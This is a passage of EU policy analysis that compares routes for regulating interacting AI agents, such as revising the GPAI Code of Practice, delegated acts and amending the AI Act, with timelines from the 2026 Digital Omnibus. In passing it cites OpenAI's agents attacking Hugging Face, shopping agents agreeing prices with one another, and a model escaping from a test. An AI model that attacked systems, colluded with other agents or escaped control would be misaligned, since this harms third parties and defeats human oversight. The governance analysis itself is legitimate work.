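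A compulsory test with several agents is the most promising candidate. Meta would have to run it if it had a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and no provider could avoid it by withdrawing its signature. But the Commission would need to define the test precisely enough for companies to know whether they had complied, which is difficult while researchers still disagree about how to test groups of agents. Signatories can try an imperfect method and revise it, whereas changing an implementing act would require another committee vote.

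The near-miss proposal shows what the EU would lose by replacing the Code altogether. Signatories can promise things that the Act doesn't require, such as sharing early warnings about their agents. The Commission can't turn all those promises into law through common rules, so a binding text might apply to every provider but require less of signatories than the Code did.

### When companies refuse a good code

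The threat of common rules could help the Commission negotiate a revision of the Code. A provider that disliked a new chapter on agents might still prefer it to binding rules that the Commission wrote without the provider's agreement.

But the threat might not work if the AI Office produces a revised Code with sensible multi-agent tests, the Commission finds it adequate, and only six companies sign. Article 56(9) lets the Commission act when a code is unfinished or inadequate, and this one would be neither. The Commission might argue that a code with so few signatories can't achieve its objectives. That would stretch the text, because paragraph 6 refers to the achievement of those objectives by "the participants", and companies that haven't signed aren't participants.

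More simply, the Commission could withdraw its favourable assessment of the 2025 version, so that nobody could keep relying on the old text to avoid the new tests. A company that refused the revised Code would then be in the same position as Meta and would have to show in some other way that it met Article 55.

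## Is the Code a faster route than amending the AI Act?

Revising the Code would probably be faster than amending the AI Act, although the Act's only amendment to date took less time than the first Code. That amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it. The first Code was published 283 days after its opening plenary. The original Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024.

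The Omnibus was still faster than the Code when both are measured from an earlier starting point. The Code took 345 days from the call for participants, and the Omnibus took 314 days from 16 September 2025, when the Commission opened its call for evidence. But the Omnibus mostly postponed or lightened duties, and its negotiators faced a hard deadline. A law that added duties for AI agents would have neither advantage.

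### How the Omnibus became law in eight months

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council each adopt a negotiating position. They then work out a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and both vote on the result.

| Step | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
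| Parliament's position and first trilogue | 26 March 2026 | 127 |
| Political agreement | 7 May 2026 | 169 |
| Parliament's final vote | 16 June 2026 | 209 |
| Council's final approval | 29 June 2026 | 222 |
| Signature | 8 July 2026 | 231 |
| Publication | 24 July 2026 | 247 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 250 |

About half the time passed before the trilogues began. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) reports that they started on the day Parliament agreed its position. They produced a deal six weeks later. The votes, signature and publication took another 78 days, even though everyone was in a hurry.

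Lawmakers hurried because the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities. Without a deal, companies would have had to follow rules that few people were ready to explain or supervise. The amendment came into force six days before the deadline. Recital 46 of its final text cites the approaching date as the reason for waiting only three days after publication instead of the usual twenty.

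The Omnibus's content also made agreement easier. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release about the June vote, describes the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, and shortened some registration forms.

The Commission saved more time by not doing an impact assessment, since it considered the changes technical. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argues that the changes were substantive and that the Commission calculated only the savings, leaving out costs such as adapting to the new rules. It also points out that the Court of Justice expects lawmakers to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The EU's Ombudsman had already made a preliminary finding of maladministration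 over how the Commission prepared an earlier omnibus, on sustainability.

A company that disliked a compulsory new test could raise the same objection about proportionality. The Commission would therefore be wise to do a full assessment before proposing duties for agents, and that could easily add a year.

### Would a law on agents move as fast?

The biggest difference is that if the 2026 negotiations had failed, the high-risk duties would have taken effect on time, which many companies and governments wanted to avoid. If a law on agents stalled, nothing would change, so its opponents would gain from any delay.

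It isn't clear that the Commission wants such a law. In September, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the necessary legal powers but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more heavily. They were weighing the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting if other countries didn't follow.

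The dispute over AI liability suggests that agreement might take a long time. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, and later withdrew it. Members of Parliament have asked for it back, but the Commission defended the withdrawal in October (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the centrist parties that support the Commission's president are split. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Benifei discussed difficulties including how to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product. A law on agent ecosystems would have to solve the same problem, with more companies in the chain.

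Preparing a proposal alone can take years. In September 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked for the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on practices such as manipulative website design. The proposal, which Pliauškaitė calls long-awaited in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, appeared almost 26 months later, on 11 November 2026. The Omnibus's 250 days are counted from its proposal, so they leave out this preparation.

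The best evidence that the EU can add duties quickly comes from the Omnibus. The measures listed in the European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), did not include a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added one to the final law. According to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026), the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, which is just over a year after the proposal.

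A provider breaks the ban by selling a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also breaks the ban if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule could forbid the sale of shopping agents that predictably agree on prices with each other, unless the provider had taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

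But few politicians wanted to defend nudifier apps, and an inspector can test one by uploading a photograph. Interacting agents are harder to legislate for. A price agreement might arise only between two particular products in a particular market, so lawyers could argue at length about whether it was foreseeable or reproducible. A rule that applied to each product separately would also miss a bank run in which every assistant works as its owner intended.

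The incidents of 2026 might produce the necessary agreement. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of von der Leyen, said after the attack on Hugging Face that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Leaders of several large AI companies have called for slower development, which could weaken industry's usual opposition. But they might not support European rules on how agents interact.

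Official work on the subject has hardly begun. The Omnibus mentions agents only once, as "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies in a list of codes for the organisations that inspect high-risk systems. Parliament voted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the final text could not take account of the attack. On 16 November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether agents should be one of its areas of work (meeting summary by Uuk).

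### What the review clause schedules

Article 112 of the AI Act tells the Commission when to check whether the law needs changing, and the Omnibus left it as it was. The dates don't help much with agents:

- **Every year**, the Commission considers whether to change the list of prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses. It doesn't have to consider the duties of model providers.
- **By 2 August 2028**, it reports on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and on whether the system of supervision needs amendments.
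- **By 2 August 2029**, it reviews the whole Act and proposes amendments where appropriate.

If the Commission waited for the general review, an amendment would come into force in April 2030 at the speed of the Omnibus, or in November 2032 at the speed of the original Act. The timing is also awkward because Europeans elect a new Parliament in June 2029, and the current Commission will be near the end of its term when the review is due.

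Article 112(10) requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of developments in technology. It sets no date, so the Commission could start at any time. A proposal in early 2028 would give negotiators a reason to finish before the election. If they didn't finish by then, the proposal could be delayed by many months while the new Parliament settled in.

### Delegated acts, guidelines and standards

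The Commission can change some parts of the Act by delegated act, without a new law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Three of these powers concern general-purpose models:

| Power | What the Commission can change | What it could do about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The computation threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities | Bring in more of the models that agents run on |
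| Article 52(4) | The criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk | Count how many agents run on a model |
| Article 53(6) | What providers must document and tell the companies that build on their models | Require them to state how they tested the model with other agents |

The power over designation criteria may be the most useful. The existing criteria already include a model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of business users. If a cheap model ran millions of shopping agents, an updated list could make it easier for the Commission to designate the model for its impact. The provider would then have the four duties of Article 55, but it would only have to assess risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition includes a condition about high-impact capabilities, which a delegated act can't remove.

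The power over documents has a similar limit. It could require a provider to describe any tests it has run with other agents, but not to run them. A provider that had run none could truthfully say so, though even that would help a bank choosing a model for its savings assistant.

Under Article 7, the Commission can also add high-risk uses by delegated act, which would impose duties on the companies that build and use agents. Each new use must fall within an area the Act already lists, such as employment or access to essential services, so the Commission couldn't use this power to cover agents in general. The duties would not apply before December 2027.

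Commission guidelines are quicker because nobody votes on them. The Commission consulted on its guidelines for general-purpose models in April 2025 and published them in July. Like the Office's guidance on the Code, they can explain existing duties but can't create new ones.

When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it listed a dozen sets of planned guidelines. None are about agents, but some could still help. One set concerns responsibilities along the value chain, and could explain a model provider's obligations to a company that combines several agents. The Commission also promised to prioritize guidance on the Act's research exemptions. It had medical research in mind, but it could use the same guidance to clarify whether the exemption covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test. The Commission has already told Soares that providers must manage systemic risks from the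 start of a model's main training run until they retire the model. Companies could rely more on that view if it were in guidelines than they can on a statement to a journalist.

The Omnibus also expanded the guidelines the Commission must write to cover the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. For example, the Commission could explain how a person should supervise a recruitment agent that negotiates with candidates' agents.

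Harmonised standards are probably the slowest of these instruments. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and delays in producing them were one of the main reasons for the Omnibus three years later. A standard for general-purpose models could specify how to test groups of agents, and would carry more legal weight than the Code.

However, a standard could undo a revision of the Code, because providers can rely on the Code only until a standard replaces it. If the AI Office added tests with several agents to the Code in 2027 and a standard without them appeared in 2029, a provider could switch to the standard and drop the tests. The Office should therefore share anything useful in a revised Code with the standards bodies early.

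### The routes compared

The times below are estimates, counted from a decision to start. The estimates for the Code and for amendment are based on the record above, and the others are based on the steps each procedure requires.

| Route | Likely time | Binding force | Who it reaches | What it can require | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting the Code | 3 to 6 months | Signatories have agreed to follow the Office's guidance, but courts need not | Signatories | More realistic tests, where the present wording supports them | Very easily, by new guidance or a court ruling |
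| Revising the Code | 6 to 9 months, plus time to sign | Voluntary | Model providers that sign | Tests with several agents, a fifth specified risk, reports of near misses | Easily, because signatories can leave |
| Common rules | 9 to 18 months, and only if the Commission finds the Code inadequate | Binding | All model providers within their scope | Details of existing duties | By another implementing act or a court ruling |
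| Delegated acts | 6 to 12 months | Binding | Mainly model providers | Wider coverage and more documentation | By another delegated act or a court ruling |
| Amending the Act | 2½ to 4 years, or under a year in an emergency | Binding | Anyone, including deployers and protocol operators | New duties and new definitions | Normally only by another law |

Amending the Act is estimated to take a year of preparation, one to two years of negotiation, and another six months to a year before the new duties apply. If the Commission began revising the Code and amending the Act in January 2027, the revised Code could be ready that October, and the amendment's duties would apply between mid-2029 and early 2031. The revised Code would therefore apply roughly two to three years sooner, but only to model providers that signed it.

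Reinterpreting the Code can take longer than necessary. The European Commission published its report on how to read Commitment 8 more than fifteen months after the Code. The procedure didn't require that much time, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities and staffing.

Binding law can also change before it takes effect, as it did when the EU postponed the original Act's duties for high-risk systems. A company that expects another omnibus might put off preparing for new duties on agents.

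### Should the Code come first?

The main argument for starting with the Code is that lawmakers don't yet know what to require. Researchers disagree about how to test groups of agents, and a bad test would be hard to remove from a law. Signatories could try several methods for a year or two and report the results to the AI Office. The Commission would then have real figures on costs and benefits for an impact assessment, which it lacked for the Omnibus.

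Staffing is another reason. The AI Office's safety unit is small and would struggle to revise the Code, draft delegated acts and prepare a new law at once, on top of enforcement. The European Commission estimated that the tasks in its Omnibus proposal would need 53 full-time posts, and that it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. Reinterpreting the present Code would take the least work and could begin immediately.

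The objection is that a voluntary fix can delay a binding one. The Commission already says it has the rules it needs, and a new chapter on agents would make that claim easier to defend. Companies could ask lawmakers to wait until the chapter had been in use for a few years. A good revision would also make common rules harder to achieve.

The EU's experience with disinformation supports both sides. Large online platforms signed a voluntary code in October 2018. In September 2020 the Commission reported shortcomings in the code, including inconsistent definitions and weak monitoring, and three months later it proposed the Digital Services Act. So the voluntary code led to a law, and its failures helped show what the law should contain. But the binding duties first applied to the largest platforms in August 2023, almost five years after the first signatures, and Twitter had left the code that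 May. Nobody can know whether the law would have come sooner without the code.

The objection is fairly weak for duties on model providers, because a year of tests could improve the law and most of the largest Western developers have already signed the Code. It is much stronger for deployers, marketplaces and the operators of agent protocols. The Code can't bind them, so they would have no new duties in the meantime, and signatories' tests would provide little evidence of how they behave. Waiting for the Code would do almost nothing to help regulate these groups, and the Commission could start collecting evidence about them now.

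The Commission could also reduce the risk of delay by announcing, when it opens a revision, that it will decide by August 2028 whether to propose a law on agents. Its report on the AI Office's powers is already due then. It could say in advance what would count in favour of a law, such as several large providers refusing to sign, or a serious failure caused mainly by companies outside the Code. This promise wouldn't be legally binding, but Parliament could hold the Commission to it.
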